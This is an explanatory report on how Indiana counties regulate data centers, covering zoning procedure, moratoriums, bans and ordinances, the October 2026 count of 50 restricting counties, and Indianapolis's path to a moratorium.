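# County restrictions on data centers in Indiana

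## Who decides whether a data center can be built in an Indiana county?

Local governments make most land-use decisions in Indiana. Outside the cities and towns, the county commissioners, an elected board, usually have the final vote, which they take after the plan commission holds a public hearing. By October 2026, at least 50 of Indiana's 92 counties had used this authority to restrict data centers through a temporary halt, an outright ban or special rules, according to Indiana Public Media's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (2026).

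### What developers want to build

A data center is a building or campus of computer servers that store and process data for cloud storage, streaming services and AI. The servers run around the clock and give off a lot of heat, so a large site can use a great deal of electricity, and also water if it is cooled by evaporation.

The Indiana Finance Authority, a state agency, sorted data centers into three classes in a December 2026 report to lawmakers. WBAA's *Indiana is offering millions in data center tax breaks* gives their sizes. An enterprise data center holds one company's internal data and covers up to 20,000 square feet. A colocation center covers up to 200,000 square feet, and a third party runs it, typically for several client companies. A hyperscale center serves a single big technology company, such as Facebook, and ranges from 50,000 to more than 400,000 square feet, or about seven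 football fields. Indiana had none of these before 2019. Because the size ranges overlap, a 100,000-square-foot building could be colocation or hyperscale, depending on who uses it.

Floor area gives only a rough idea of a data center's demands on its surroundings, so many people in the field use megawatts instead. A megawatt is a million watts and measures the rate at which a site uses electricity at a given moment. Researchers for the South Dakota Legislature estimated that 80,000 American households use roughly 100 megawatts. At that rate, the 390-megawatt project that Google is planning in Monrovia, in central Indiana, would need as much power as about 312,000 households. There is no agreed threshold for "hyperscale." The International Energy Agency sets it at 100 megawatts, while Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Thiele, in *Data centers*, that a site using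 50 to 175 megawatts or more could qualify.

Diorio also said all the companies want places where they can build quickly. Indiana offered open land, reliable power, fiber-optic lines and a construction workforce. InkFreeNews' *Data Center Wave Stalls As Indiana Communities Push Back* (2025) adds low taxes to the list. Since 2019, the state has exempted qualifying data centers from its 7% sales tax on equipment and electricity. Indiana Public Media's *Indiana counties increasingly turn to local restrictions* (2026) cites research estimating that Indiana had 38 working data centers and another 37 planned or under construction at the start of 2026.

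### The bodies that hold the power

Purdue Extension's *Battery Storage Ordinances in Indiana* found that 82 of the state's 92 counties have planning and zoning. A zoning ordinance is a local law that divides land into districts and lists what owners may build in each. In the other ten counties, a developer building on unincorporated land (land outside any city or town) does not need a county rezoning.

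In most counties the commissioners, who run the county's executive branch, adopt the zoning ordinance and vote on every change to it. A separate county council of seven or nine members controls the county's money, an arrangement that the National Association of Counties (NACo) describes as unique to Indiana. A developer who wants a local tax abatement, a reduction in property tax for a set number of years, therefore has to persuade the council as well.

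The plan commission drafts the county's comprehensive plan (its long-term policy on land), holds the hearings on zoning changes and recommends for or against them. Commissions generally have seven to nine members, according to *Preemption and Utility Declination*, a set of training slides by Buchheit, a land planner at an Indiana law firm. Most members are citizens who hold no elected office. Others sit because of a post they hold, such as county surveyor or agricultural extension educator.

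The board of zoning appeals, which usually has five members, works more like a court. It hears requests from landowners to depart from the ordinance, appeals against staff decisions, and applications for uses that the ordinance allows only case by case.

Three counties differ from the rest of the state. In two of them, St. Joseph County, around South Bend, and Lake County, in the state's northwest corner, the county council is the legislative body, so it votes on zoning instead of the commissioners. The council there also has the final say on some matters that a board of zoning appeals would settle by itself elsewhere.

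Marion County shares a consolidated government with Indianapolis. Its legislative body is the City-County Council, and its plan commission is the Metropolitan Development Commission. A hearing examiner may review a project first. The examiner recommended approval of a data center by the Seattle developer Sabey on February 26, 2026, according to the local news site Mirror Indy. The council has a smaller role in rezoning than county commissioners do elsewhere. Under the Indiana Code, a rezoning that the commission has sent to the council takes effect unless the council votes at its next regular meeting to schedule a hearing. The member whose district contains the land may ask for one. The council does vote on changes to the zoning rules themselves. The commission voted 5–3 on July 1, 2026 to recommend a set of rules for data centers, according to WBAA's *Nearly a third of Indiana counties have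 moved to restrict data centers* (2026), and the proposal then moved to the council.

### Why county zoning stops at the city limits

A city or town has its own legislative body and may have its own plan commission, so the county's rules normally cover only unincorporated land. In June 2026 the Boone County commissioners approved a one-year halt on data centers, but only for the unincorporated parts of the county, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Boone County passes moratorium on data center development* (2026). The halt does not apply in the Boone County city of Lebanon, where Meta plans a campus costing more than $10 billion. Owen County adopted its own halt in September 2026, but it did not cover the towns of Spencer and Gosport. Spencer had approved a similar halt the night before, and Gosport was considering one.

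The Indiana Code allows some cities and towns to plan for adjoining unincorporated land up to two miles beyond their limits. *Powers; county-municipal plan commission* (2017), a section of the Code, also allows a city or town to adopt the county's plan commission as its own. A developer therefore has to check which body has jurisdiction over a particular field and can't rely on the county map alone.

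### One project from option to permit

Suppose a company wants to build a hyperscale data center campus on 500 acres of farmland in a county where the commissioners make the decision. The land is zoned for agriculture, and the county's ordinance does not allow data centers in that zone.

The company would probably begin by buying options from the farmers. An option is a paid right to buy the land at an agreed price before a set date, so the company can drop the purchase if the zoning fails. Bryce Gustafson of the Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer and environmental group, told Thiele that talks with local officials generally start months before any announcement. Officials often sign non-disclosure agreements. Diorio said these let community leaders see proprietary details they would not otherwise get, but Gustafson said they had made residents distrustful. The private meetings themselves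 are lawful. Indiana courts treat a rezoning as a political decision, and in *Ogden v. Premier Properties* (2001) the Court of Appeals saw nothing illegal in a legislator meeting business people before a vote.

The next step is the application. Purdue Extension's *Legislative and Administrative Approval Procedures* describes the steps in the 600 Series, the part of Indiana's planning statute on adopting and amending zoning ordinances. The plan commission or the commissioners can start a rezoning, but in this case the landowners would file a petition, and the signers must own at least half of the land. Planning staff review the petition and write a report.

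The plan commission must then hold a public hearing within 60 days, with at least ten days' notice to the public and interested parties. It has another 60 days to vote. It can send the petition to the county commissioners with a favorable recommendation, an unfavorable one, or none, and it has ten business days to certify the result to them.

The commissioners have 90 days to vote, and they are free to go against the plan commission's recommendation. If they deadlock or otherwise fail to act in that time, the petition takes effect if the recommendation was favorable and fails if it was unfavorable or if there was none. Opponents therefore need the commissioners to vote a petition down only when the plan commission has recommended it. If a petition fails, the plan commission may have a rule that prevents it from being refiled for up to a year.

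Some counties use a faster procedure that the statute also permits. Under this procedure, a rezoning with a favorable recommendation takes effect after 30 days or less without a vote by the commissioners, unless they or an aggrieved person request a vote in time.

The standard process would last a little over seven months if each body took all the time it is allowed. Gustafson has seen it take as little as a month, which leaves neighbors few chances to organize after they hear of a project.

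Even after the land is rezoned, the ordinance may require the plan commission to approve a detailed development plan, or the board of zoning appeals to hold a separate hearing. The company then needs an improvement location permit before it can build. This local document confirms that a proposed structure complies with the zoning rules.

### Where a rezoning and a variance differ

A rezoning moves land into another category, such as from agricultural to industrial. A use variance keeps the category but lets one owner use the land in a way the category forbids. Either could in theory allow a data center on farmland, but different people decide each one and apply very different tests.

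The commissioners have wide discretion over rezonings. By statute, they must pay "reasonable regard" to the comprehensive plan, current conditions, the most desirable use of the land, property values and responsible growth. The Indiana Supreme Court held in *Borsuk v. Town of St. John* (2005) that they need not satisfy every factor. Buchheit describes the decision as "at will," meaning the legislative body can approve the rezoning or not.

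A use variance goes to the board of zoning appeals, whose members must be impartial and must put their findings in writing. The applicant has to prove five things:

- that the project will not injure public health, safety, morals or general welfare;
- that it will not substantially harm the use and value of adjacent property;
- that the need for the variance comes from some condition peculiar to the property;
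- that strict application of the ordinance would cause unnecessary hardship;
- that approval would not interfere substantially with the comprehensive plan.

Failing any one of them defeats the request. The third and fourth look especially hard to meet for a data center on good farmland. A peculiar condition has to be a feature of the land itself, such as an odd shape, not the owner's wish to use it differently. On hardship, the Court of Appeals reversed a variance for a sand and gravel operation in *Beaver Gravel Corp. v. Valdovich* (2025) because the evidence did not show that the property could no longer be used for farming or another permitted use. A developer with an option to buy 500 acres of productive cropland would face the same objection.

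In counties with an "area" plan commission, one of three types under Indiana law, the board of zoning appeals generally cannot grant use variances. In Lake and St. Joseph counties, the board only makes a recommendation on them, and the legislative body decides. A large campus on farmland will therefore usually need a rezoning. Developers can still ask the board for a variance from development standards, such as height limits or the required distance from a property line. For that they need to show only "practical difficulties", rather than meet the hardship and peculiar-condition tests for use variances.

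All of this assumes that the ordinance bars data centers from the land. An ordinance may instead allow them by right in industrial districts, so a company that owns industrial land doesn't need the commissioners to vote on allowing a data center there. It may allow them by special exception, which the board of zoning appeals is expected to grant if the project meets the ordinance's standards. Or it may not mention data centers, and staff may have to judge whether one resembles a use the ordinance already lists. Counties that want more control have to change their rules before an application arrives.

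### Moratorium, ban and regulating ordinance

A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications to build. Steuben County adopted a six-month moratorium on September 15, 2026, and Marion County's runs through the end of 2027. A halt on construction does not necessarily stop a rezoning. Heather Huntington, Owen County's planning administrator, told Indiana Public Media that developers in other counties had rezoned land during a moratorium (*Owen County approves one-year moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Owen County's moratorium also blocks rezoning for a future data center.

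A ban is a zoning rule with no end date under which data centers are not a permitted use anywhere in the county's jurisdiction. GIANT fm's *Marshall County Commissioners enact permanent ban on data centers* reported that the commissioners adopted a ban in place of a one-year moratorium. County leaders thought the ban might be the first in the state. Although it is called permanent, later commissioners could amend it through the 600 Series procedure used for any other change to the zoning text.

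A regulating ordinance permits data centers on stated conditions. Lake County's ordinance sets requirements for noise, distance from neighbors, water and the eventual dismantling of the site. Owen County is using its year to write its own. The draft was about 13 pages long in September 2026, and officials were considering a cap on the size or acreage of each development.

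## What did the October 2026 count of county restrictions measure?

The figure of at least 50 counties comes from a tracker of county rules on data centers kept by the Environmental Resilience Institute (ERI) at Indiana University. WFYI, the public broadcaster in Indianapolis, published the figure on October 21, 2026, in a story that the Cincinnati station WVXU and Indiana Public Media also carried. ERI had found 32 counties with moratoriums, 14 with ordinances regulating data centers and four that did not permit them. These add up to 50, so ERI seems to have put each county in only one category, even if the county had both a moratorium and an older ordinance.

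The tracker is broad partly because of its purpose. Janet McCabe, a senior adviser at ERI, said the institute hoped to offer examples to communities considering their first data center proposal, according to Indiana Public Media's *Indiana counties increasingly turn to local restrictions as data center development grows*. Counties writing an ordinance need models, so it makes sense to collect ordinances as well as moratoriums and bans. ERI includes any ordinance that sets planning, design or reporting requirements specifically for data centers. Even a county that only makes developers report their water use could qualify, as could Lake County, whose long list of requirements McCabe thought might be the most comprehensive in the state.

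### From 30 counties to 50

WFYI reported an earlier version of the count in July 2026, and Indiana Public Media reported another for August. The percentages below are shares of all 92 counties.

| ERI count, 2026 | Moratoriums | Regulating ordinances | Bans | All restrictions | Moratoriums and bans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 17 | 11 | 2 | 30 (33%) | 19 (21%) |
| August | 24 | 13 | 3 | 40 (43%) | 27 (29%) |
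| October | 32 | 14 | 4 | 50 (54%) | 36 (39%) |

The total rose by 20 counties between July and October, and moratoriums made up 15 of the 20. Probably more than 15 counties adopted new moratoriums, though. Therese Dorau, ERI's assistant director for climate policy and implementation, told WFYI that several counties had turned their moratoriums into permanent bans or ordinances, which moves a county to a different column of the table without changing the total. If all five of the additional ordinances and bans replaced earlier moratoriums, 20 counties must have adopted new moratoriums since July to bring that column up to 32.

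Moratoriums made up almost two-thirds of the October total, and most of them have an end date. Steuben County's expires in mid-March 2027 and Marion County's at the end of that year. The number of counties with a restriction in force could therefore fall without any county repealing one.

### How many counties had stopped data centers?

The WFYI story's headline accurately referred to counties that "restrict" data centers, but the text was less precise. According to the version on Indiana Public Media, about thirty communities had enacted "some form of ban" by July, and that number had since grown to at least 50. Of July's 30 counties, only two had a ban, 17 had moratoriums, and 11 had ordinances under which a company could still build. A reader who took the sentence literally would think that more than half of Indiana's counties had banned data centers, but only four, or about 4%, had done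 so in October.

A week later, WFYI was more careful, saying in Indiana Public Media's *Here's where Indiana candidates stand on data centers before Election Day* (2026) that more than half of the counties had passed restrictions, such as a zoning regulation, a temporary moratorium or an outright ban.

Without the regulating ordinances, the October total drops from 50 counties to 36, or 39% of the state's 92 counties. The news organization Free Press Indiana used the lower figure in a November story on tax breaks, *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers* (Indiana Public Media), which reported moratoriums or bans in 36 counties. That figure is more useful to a company that wants to know where it cannot currently get a new project approved, while 50 is the number of counties that have made rules specifically for data centers.

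The percentages also depend on which counties are included. Purdue Extension found that ten counties have no zoning, so they have no ordinance to amend. If all the counties on ERI's list are among the other 82, then 61% of those 82 had some restriction by October, and 44% had a moratorium or ban.

There is still a case for counting the ordinances, because a strict one can keep out nearly as many data centers as a ban. The Parke County commissioners said they had "no interest" in a data center, but their attorney, Nick Sauter, warned them that they could not ban data centers outright. GIANT fm's *Parke County commissioners take action against data centers* reported that they instead decided to allow a data center only if it has its own independent electric system and does not use local water. Having to supply its own power may deter a company more than a six-month moratorium would.

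Miami County shows the opposite problem, because a count like ERI's would still include the county if it replaced its moratorium with a data center ordinance. Its plan commission voted to recommend that change in May 2026, according to Indiana Public Media's *How data centers are defining some local Indiana elections* (2026). Hundreds of residents came to speak against the ordinance, which they saw as a way of letting data centers in. One of them, an apple farmer named Jason McClure, went to file as a candidate for county commissioner the next day and wants to bring the moratorium back.

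### Which counties were in the 50?

WFYI did not name all 50 counties, and it is unclear how some of the ones it did name fit into the count. DeKalb County's six-month moratorium had expired earlier in October. WFYI described the measure Steuben County passed on September 15 as the most recent, but Indiana Public Media had reported that Owen County adopted a moratorium a week later. Starke County approved a ban on October 19, two days before WFYI published its story.

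Starke County would have been in the total in any case. It had had a moratorium since December 2025, according to Moratorium Nation's *Indiana Moratoria* (2026), an inventory by Michael Bommarito, who compiles open data on local moratoriums across the country. The only uncertainty is whether ERI was already counting its restriction as a ban.

If ERI's list ended with the Steuben measure, it would have left out Owen County, counted Starke County as a moratorium, and might still have included DeKalb County. An updated list would add Owen County, drop DeKalb County and move Starke County to the bans. It would still have 50 restrictions, made up of 31 moratoriums, five bans and 14 ordinances, so 36 would be moratoriums or bans. If DeKalb County had adopted the permanent rules it was drafting, it would count as an ordinance and bring the total to 51.

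WFYI reported that 32 counties "have passed" moratoriums, which remains true of a county after its moratorium expires. Shelby County passed a six-month moratorium on February 23, 2026, according to Moratorium Nation, so it would have run out in late August unless the county extended or replaced it. Such cases barely change the result, though there may be others. An error of one or two counties would matter less than the decision to include the 14 ordinances.

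### Why other trackers give different totals

Bommarito's inventory listed 11 measures in Indiana as of April 2026, while ERI found 30 counties with restrictions about two months later. Many counties acted in the meantime, but the two sources also count different things.

Bommarito counts only moratoriums, so his list leaves out counties that regulate data centers without having paused them first. It also leaves out Cass County, which approved an outright ban in April, according to Axios' *No more delays for Indy's data center rules* (2026). He keeps moratoriums on the list after they end. Two of the 11 were no longer in force. Marshall County had replaced its moratorium with a ban, and White County had adopted permanent zoning rules. ERI's tracker would presumably list each of these two counties once, under the rule it has now.

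The national dataset, *Moratorium Nation* (2026), covers solar and wind farms, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining as well as data centers, with 222 measures in 30 states. Some of the Indiana moratoriums began with disputes over these other technologies. Putnam County's followed a dispute over a solar project, and it halts small nuclear reactors, solar and wind as well as data centers. Dearborn County adopted its moratorium partly because of opposition to possible solar projects. Both moratoriums stop data centers, so they belong in a count of data center restrictions, but they are weaker evidence that residents were worried about data centers in particular.

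Bommarito's summary for Indiana lists nine moratoriums in force and none pending, but his table marks three of them, in Huntington, Putnam and Starke counties, as "pending." The detailed entries describe all three as active, so the label seems to refer to the permanent rules these counties were still writing. A reader who used only the table would count six moratoriums in force.

Bommarito was also missing the signed document, its number or both for five of the 11 measures. His entry for Pulaski County places the plan commission's hearing before the commissioners' vote, but it dates the hearing January 26, 2026, and the vote January 20. At least one of the dates, or the order of events, must be wrong. Anyone who builds a tracker from meeting summaries and news reports will find gaps like these, and careful people may fill them differently.

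Axios counted a dozen Indiana counties with pauses in mid-June, after Boone County passed its moratorium. ERI's figure a few weeks later was at least 17. Five more counties could have adopted pauses in that time, since the numbers were rising quickly, or Axios could have missed some. Neither total comes with a list of counties that would show which explanation is right.

Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* reports that the National League of Cities had found at least 76 cities, counties and towns nationwide that had enacted or attempted a moratorium or ban. Nearly 40 of them were in Georgia, according to the League's tracker and another at Georgia Tech.

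### People, land and cities

A count of counties weights each one equally, so it doesn't show what share of residents live in counties with restrictions. Marion County had about 977,000 residents in the 2020 census, roughly one in seven people in Indiana, while Owen County had about 21,000, but each adds one moratorium to the total. More than half of the counties could therefore have restrictions while fewer than half of the state's residents live in them, or the share of residents could be much higher than 54%.

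The count also doesn't adjust for land area. Allen County, the largest in the state, covers about 660 square miles, and Ohio County, the smallest, covers fewer than 90. Developers are interested in only some of that land, because a hyperscale campus needs a large site with access to a lot of power. A ban in a county with no suitable sites would add as much to the count as one in a county where several companies hold options on farmland.

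A county's rules usually cover only its unincorporated land. Shelby County's moratorium did not stop the city of Shelbyville from annexing and rezoning land for a project by the developer Prologis, so the county could be on ERI's list while a data center went ahead inside it.

Cities and towns can also have their own restrictions. In Columbus, data centers are a permitted use, but the city council now requires each one to get approval from the board of zoning appeals, Mayor Mary Ferdon said in Indiana Public Media's *Columbus adds oversight to data center proposals* (2026). Developers had asked about sites there but had not submitted any proposals. A tally of county governments omits city rules like this one and the moratorium in the town of Spencer, so it can understate the restrictions in some places as well as overstate them in others.

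Moratoriums can also differ widely in length and scope. Franklin County's first one lasted two months, and the county then extended it by a year. Huntington County's has no fixed end date and lasts until the plan commission has had time to develop new regulations. Starke County's applied to "hyperscale" data centers, which it defined as those of 5,000 square feet or more. That is a tenth of the Indiana Finance Authority's minimum size for the term, so the moratorium would have stopped some fairly small buildings.

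A county can restrict data centers without having turned a project away. For eight of the 11 moratoriums in his inventory, Bommarito identified no data center application or named project in the county. The other three were in Fulton County, where a company had proposed a 500-megawatt site near Akron; White County, where there was a proposal near Wolcott; and Shelby County, where the project was inside the city. DeKalb County acted because officials worried that a developer might apply before the county could write new rules, and so gain the right to be judged by the existing ones. In September, Owen County Commissioner Norman Warner said that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet asked to build a data center there.

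## How did restrictions spread from one county to fifty?

Marshall County, in northern Indiana, adopted the state's first county moratorium on data centers on February 3, 2025. White County adopted the second more than eight months later. Putnam County followed in November, then Starke and Franklin counties in December. By mid-April 2026, counties had adopted 11 moratoriums. The dates, lengths and causes below come from Bommarito's inventory, Moratorium Nation.

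| County | Date | Length | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall | Feb. 3, 2025 | 2 years | Data center proposals elsewhere in northern Indiana |
| White | Oct. 20, 2025 | 6 months | Proposed data center near Wolcott |
| Putnam | Nov. 17, 2025 | 1 year | Dispute over a solar farm |
| Starke | Dec. 15, 2025 | Up to 1 year | No standards for hyperscale data centers |
| Franklin | Dec. 24, 2025 | 2 months, then 12 more | Ambiguous zoning code |
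| Pulaski | Jan. 20, 2026 | 1 year | No data center rules in the code |
| Huntington | Feb. 23, 2026 | No fixed end | Fear of an application before the county had standards |
| Shelby | Feb. 23, 2026 | 6 months | Wish to write an ordinance before taking applications |
| Dearborn | Feb. 24, 2026 | Up to 1 year | Opposition to possible solar farms |
| Fulton | Mar. 2, 2026 | 1 year | Proposed data center near Akron |
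| DeKalb | Apr. 13, 2026 | 6 months | Fear of an application before the county had rules |

Four of these counties acted between February 23 and March 2. On June 15 the Boone County commissioners voted for a one-year moratorium. WRTV, an Indianapolis television station, reported that officials wanted time to study the effects on farming, infrastructure and the county's rural character. Marion County followed on August 19, Steuben County on September 15 and Owen County on September 22.

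The eleventh moratorium came 14 months after the first. ERI's count of moratoriums then rose by 15 in the three and a half months after early July. The regulating ordinances are harder to date because WFYI reported how many there were but not when each county adopted its own. Some could be older than Marshall County's moratorium.

### What prompted the first moratoriums

White and Fulton counties were responding to specific proposals. In White County, residents opposed a data center near Wolcott, and the county's zoning ordinance did not adequately address the effects of such a project. In Fulton County, which has about 20,000 people, Decennial Group wanted to build a 500-megawatt data center on 300 acres near Akron. The South Dakota researchers estimated that it would need as much power as 400,000 households.

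Shelby County's pause had no effect on a nearby project inside the city of Shelbyville. The county wanted an ordinance and an advisory group in place before it accepted applications for land under its jurisdiction.

In Putnam and Dearborn counties, concerns about development rules began with solar farms and extended to data centers. A dispute over an EnergyRe solar project left Putnam County officials worried that the county's rules did not adequately cover newer technologies, including data centers. After Linea Energy proposed a solar farm in Manchester Township, Dearborn County decided to review its rules for solar farms, battery storage and data centers together.

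Marshall and Huntington counties also considered data centers alongside battery storage and carbon capture. These projects are similar to a planning office because each can put a large industrial facility on farmland under a zoning code that predates it. Counties that had already argued over solar farms probably found it easier to pause another unfamiliar use.

The other six counties, including Marshall and Huntington, had no known data center projects. Marshall County had seen Amazon build at New Carlisle, in neighboring St. Joseph County. Pulaski County wanted to settle its rules on lighting, noise, water use and distance from neighbors before anyone applied.

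A county with no known project may still have a secret one. The Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism and the magazine Limestone Post examined 46 existing, proposed or withdrawn data centers in Indiana and found non-disclosure agreements in seven cases. They then asked 26 communities for records, according to Indiana Public Media's *How NDAs are hiding data center details from the public* (2026). Officials in two places had signed agreements, 12 communities said they had no such records, and 12 never replied. There is no evidence that any of the six counties was hiding a project, but residents had some reason to doubt official assurances.

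### Why counties feared an early application

DeKalb County worried that an early applicant would gain a vested right to be judged under the county's old rules. Huntington County gave a similar reason for its moratorium.

A moratorium reduces the risk that developers will file before new rules take effect, because a county can adopt one much faster than a full set of rules. DeKalb County's plan commission recommended a moratorium on April 8, 2026, and the commissioners approved it five days later. The committee writing the permanent rules, led by zoning administrator Chris Gaumer, aimed to have a draft by early fall. Without the moratorium, developers would have had about five months' warning of the new rules and a good reason to file before then.

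The risk is greatest on industrial land, where the existing code may permit a data center or be unclear about whether it does. Franklin County cited this kind of ambiguity when it adopted its moratorium.

Residents often feared instead that officials would approve a project before anyone could organize against it. Gina and Darin Madsen of Monrovia received a letter on January 24, 2025, inviting them to a meeting about a possible data center. The meeting was on February 10, and the Morgan County commissioners unanimously rezoned the 391-acre site eight days later. The commissioners had signed an agreement not to name the company, and the Madsens learned only in October that it was Google.

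Better rules might not have helped the Madsens. The commissioners could have refused the rezoning, but they approved it. A moratorium would have stopped the project only if those same commissioners had adopted one.

### How Indianapolis came to pause data centers

In 2025 Google wanted to build a data center on about 500 acres in Franklin Township, on the south side of Marion County. The project needed rezoning, so the district's council member could "call down" the proposal for a vote by the full City-County Council. Google withdrew that September. Indiana Public Media's *Decatur Township residents sue to block $4B data center* (2026) credits this council oversight with stopping the project.

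Sabey, the Seattle developer, asked the commission for a use variance instead of a new rezoning for its 130-acre campus in Decatur Township, on the southwest side. The council cannot call down a use variance. The city had rezoned the land, the site of a planned business park, for retail and light manufacturing in 2020. The city had no zoning category for data centers, and Sabey's side argued that the existing industrial zoning was appropriate, according to Indiana Public Media's *Indianapolis approves plan to build $4B data center in Decatur Township* (2026).

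Pat Andrews, who chairs the land use committee of the Decatur Township Civic Council, a neighborhood organization, said that in 30 years she had never seen variances used this way. She believed Sabey had done it to keep the project away from the council. Sabey's representatives said they had worked with the community. They promised to pay all the center's energy costs and to help improve nearby roads. They won the support of construction unions, the Indy Chamber and the utility AES Indiana.

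Residents asked the city to delay its decision until it had rules for data centers, but the commission approved the variance on March 18, 2026.

#### The lawsuit over Sabey's variance

On April 17 the civic council and a group of residents asked Marion Superior Court 5 to overturn the approval. They called the variance a "disguised rezoning" and argued it did not meet the legal standards. According to WRTV's *Lawsuit aims to halt $4 billion data center project in Indianapolis*, they also said the project conflicted with the city's plan for shops, offices and homes in the area. Mirror Indy (2026) reported that the plaintiffs also claimed that the defendants may have held meetings that should have been public, and that the land should return to its pre-2020 zoning.

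The conflict with the city's plan bears on one of the five tests for a use variance. Sabey could also have difficulty meeting the hardship test, since the zoning already allowed retail and light manufacturing on the land. Sabey could counter that the land was still undeveloped six years after the 2020 rezoning.

A judge may never decide these questions, because on June 15 the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that the petition did not meet all the statute's requirements. Gabriel (2026) reported in Mirror Indy that both sides would hold a status conference on June 29. In October, the Decatur Township Civic Council was still asking for donations on its website, *Citizens Serving to Make a Good Community Better* (2026). The site mentioned no ruling, but the council had last updated its account of the lawsuit on June 1.

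The city has continued to support the project in the meantime. On September 16, the commission approved more than $240 million in tax breaks for it (Cassel, 2026, *City approves $240 million tax break for data center developer's Decatur Township*).

#### A request for a pause and a draft of new rules

On May 4 the City-County Council unanimously passed a resolution asking the commission to stop approving data centers until the city had adopted zoning rules for them. The same night, it approved a rezoning for a data center by the California developer Metrobloks in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood. Councilor Jesse Brown tried to pull that rezoning from the agenda and force a public hearing, but only the district's own councilor, Ron Gibson, could do so, and he supported the project, according to Indy Politics (2026), a political news site.

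The resolution was not binding. Michael-Paul Hart, a Republican councilor who voted for it, called it "political theater," and the commission did not discuss a moratorium at its meeting two days later. At the time, Mirror Indy wrote that Marion County was unlikely to adopt one.

City planning staff had already published draft rules in April. The rules would create a special-use zoning district, SU-47, and require a full rezoning and a public hearing for every new data center, according to Axios' *The City-County Council passed a data center moratorium. Here's what's next* (2026). This would let the council intervene in each project and prevent other developers from copying Sabey. The draft would also limit noise to 65 decibels at the property line and require developers to submit water and noise plans, along with written confirmation from their utility that it could supply enough electricity.

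Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indy advances data center zoning district, ignores calls for moratorium* (2026) reported that the city had modeled SU-47 on its rules for medium industrial development. Critics thought these rules did too little about health and the environment. In late April, a group of residents began meeting to write their own ordinance, drawing on examples from Indiana and other states. The commission was expected to vote on the city's version on May 20 but did not vote until July 1. It recommended SU-47 but did not adopt the pause that many residents at the meeting wanted.

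#### From the committee vote to the moratorium

On July 13, Council President Maggie Lewis proposed adding a moratorium to the SU-47 ordinance. More than two dozen people testified before the council committee, and all but one supported a moratorium. Mayor Joe Hogsett, who had said he was neutral on zoning decisions, announced his support during the hearing. The committee backed the amendment 10–3. Mirror Indy reported that the vote followed party lines, with the three Republicans objecting that the amendment did not define a data center.

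The full council could not vote until August 10, and the commission then had to approve the change. Hart and another Republican, Derek Cahill, warned of a "gold rush" of applications in the meantime. DeKalb County had worried about the same problem, and the city had now announced its moratorium about five weeks in advance. Brown asked the commission to impose a pause at its July 15 meeting.

Instead, the commission voted 6–1 at that meeting to let the Georgia developer DC Blox build a data center campus on the site of a former Ford plant on the east side. DC Blox had also asked for a use variance, so the council had no vote on this project either.

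The council passed the moratorium 23–1 on August 10, and the commission approved it 6–0 on August 19. Indy Politics reported that the amendment bars the "permitting or allowance" of any data center in the commission's jurisdiction, which appears to cover variances as well as rezonings. The moratorium lasts through December 31, 2027, while a committee studies data centers and proposes permanent rules.

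The moratorium does not affect the Sabey, Metrobloks or DC Blox projects, because the city had already approved them. Opponents have gone to court over all three. Arie Lipinski, the attorney in the Sabey case, is also handling a suit against the Metrobloks project, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Martindale-Brightwood residents cite environmental concerns in suit against data center plan*.

On August 14 two neighbors, an activist group and a charter school organization asked the court that has the Sabey case to review the DC Blox variance. They also wanted the court to stop construction while it considered the case, Benson (2026) reported in *Eastsiders file judicial review petition for DC Blox data center approval*. They argue that DC Blox did not satisfy the five tests for a use variance. The developer has since withdrawn its request for a tax abatement.

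Hart cast the council's only vote against the moratorium. He said he would rather have clear development standards. He also told Blanchard (2026), another Mirror Indy reporter, that the councilors who take office in 2028 will know less about data centers than the current ones, while developers will have learned more. The moratorium expires less than two months after the November 2027 city election, when the mayor's office and all 25 council seats are on the ballot, so current councilors don't have to vote on extending or lifting it before the election.

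### Why so many counties acted so quickly

The evidence is strongest for two explanations that work together. Counties found that their zoning rules did not deal with data centers, and they learned from other counties that they could pause applications while they wrote new rules. Ten of the 11 entries in Bommarito's inventory mention a need to write or review zoning rules. The exception, Marshall County, wanted time to study data centers and several energy technologies before it allowed applications. These official reasons may be incomplete, since citing a need for time to plan sounds better than citing residents' anger.

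The map suggests that counties copied their neighbors. Marshall, Starke, Pulaski, Fulton, White and Cass counties form a continuous block in the north, and Franklin and Dearborn counties share a border in the southeast. But neighbors could also have acted at similar times because the same developers were looking for land in all of them.

Owen County provides more direct evidence, since its officials decided to block rezonings after looking at other counties' moratoriums, according to Indiana Public Media.

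Organized residents mattered in Indianapolis. Randi Berryman, who lives in Decatur Township, started the group Protect Decatur Township after becoming worried that her neighbors had not heard about Sabey's plans. She recruited four other people within about a month, Mirror Indy reported, and they began working on yard signs, a petition and social media accounts. The group says on its fundraising page that it spent more than two months knocking on doors. It did not stop Sabey, but campaigns like this one kept the issue before the council until it voted for a moratorium.

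Statewide groups also organized, with the Citizens Action Coalition and the Hoosier Environmental Council calling on local governments to adopt moratoriums. On February 24, 2026, more than 200 people from 40 counties attended a "People's Hearing" in Indianapolis organized by Hoosier Action, a community group from southern Indiana, according to WBAA's *At a pivotal moment for data centers, Indiana lawmakers take little action* (2026). The turnout shows that opposition already extended well beyond the places with famous projects. The hearing can't explain that week's cluster of moratoriums, however, because Huntington and Shelby counties had acted the day before.

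The opposition also crossed party lines. Will Stauffer, an organizer with Hoosier Action, said he had never seen an issue with broader political support. Rural counties that vote heavily Republican adopted moratoriums months before Democratic Indianapolis did. The July committee vote in Indianapolis split by party, with Hart and two other Republicans opposing the moratorium. In August, Hart cast the only "no" and only one of the 25 councilors did not vote, so at least one of the other two Republicans must have voted for it. This broad support makes a moratorium a fairly safe vote for a county commissioner of either party.

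The lack of state rules helps explain why counties acted. Janet McCabe of ERI told WBAA that there was little state or federal regulation specifically for data centers and that local governments were struggling to catch up. Lawmakers filed nearly a dozen bills on data centers in the 2026 session, which ended on February 27, but advanced little new regulation. One failed bill would have required the state's utility regulator to study growing electricity demand from data centers and other large users.

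However, this does little to explain when counties adopted restrictions, or why some did and others didn't. The state had no such rules in the summer of 2025 either, when Marshall County was the only county with a moratorium. The 42 counties outside ERI's October count were under the same state laws as the other 50.

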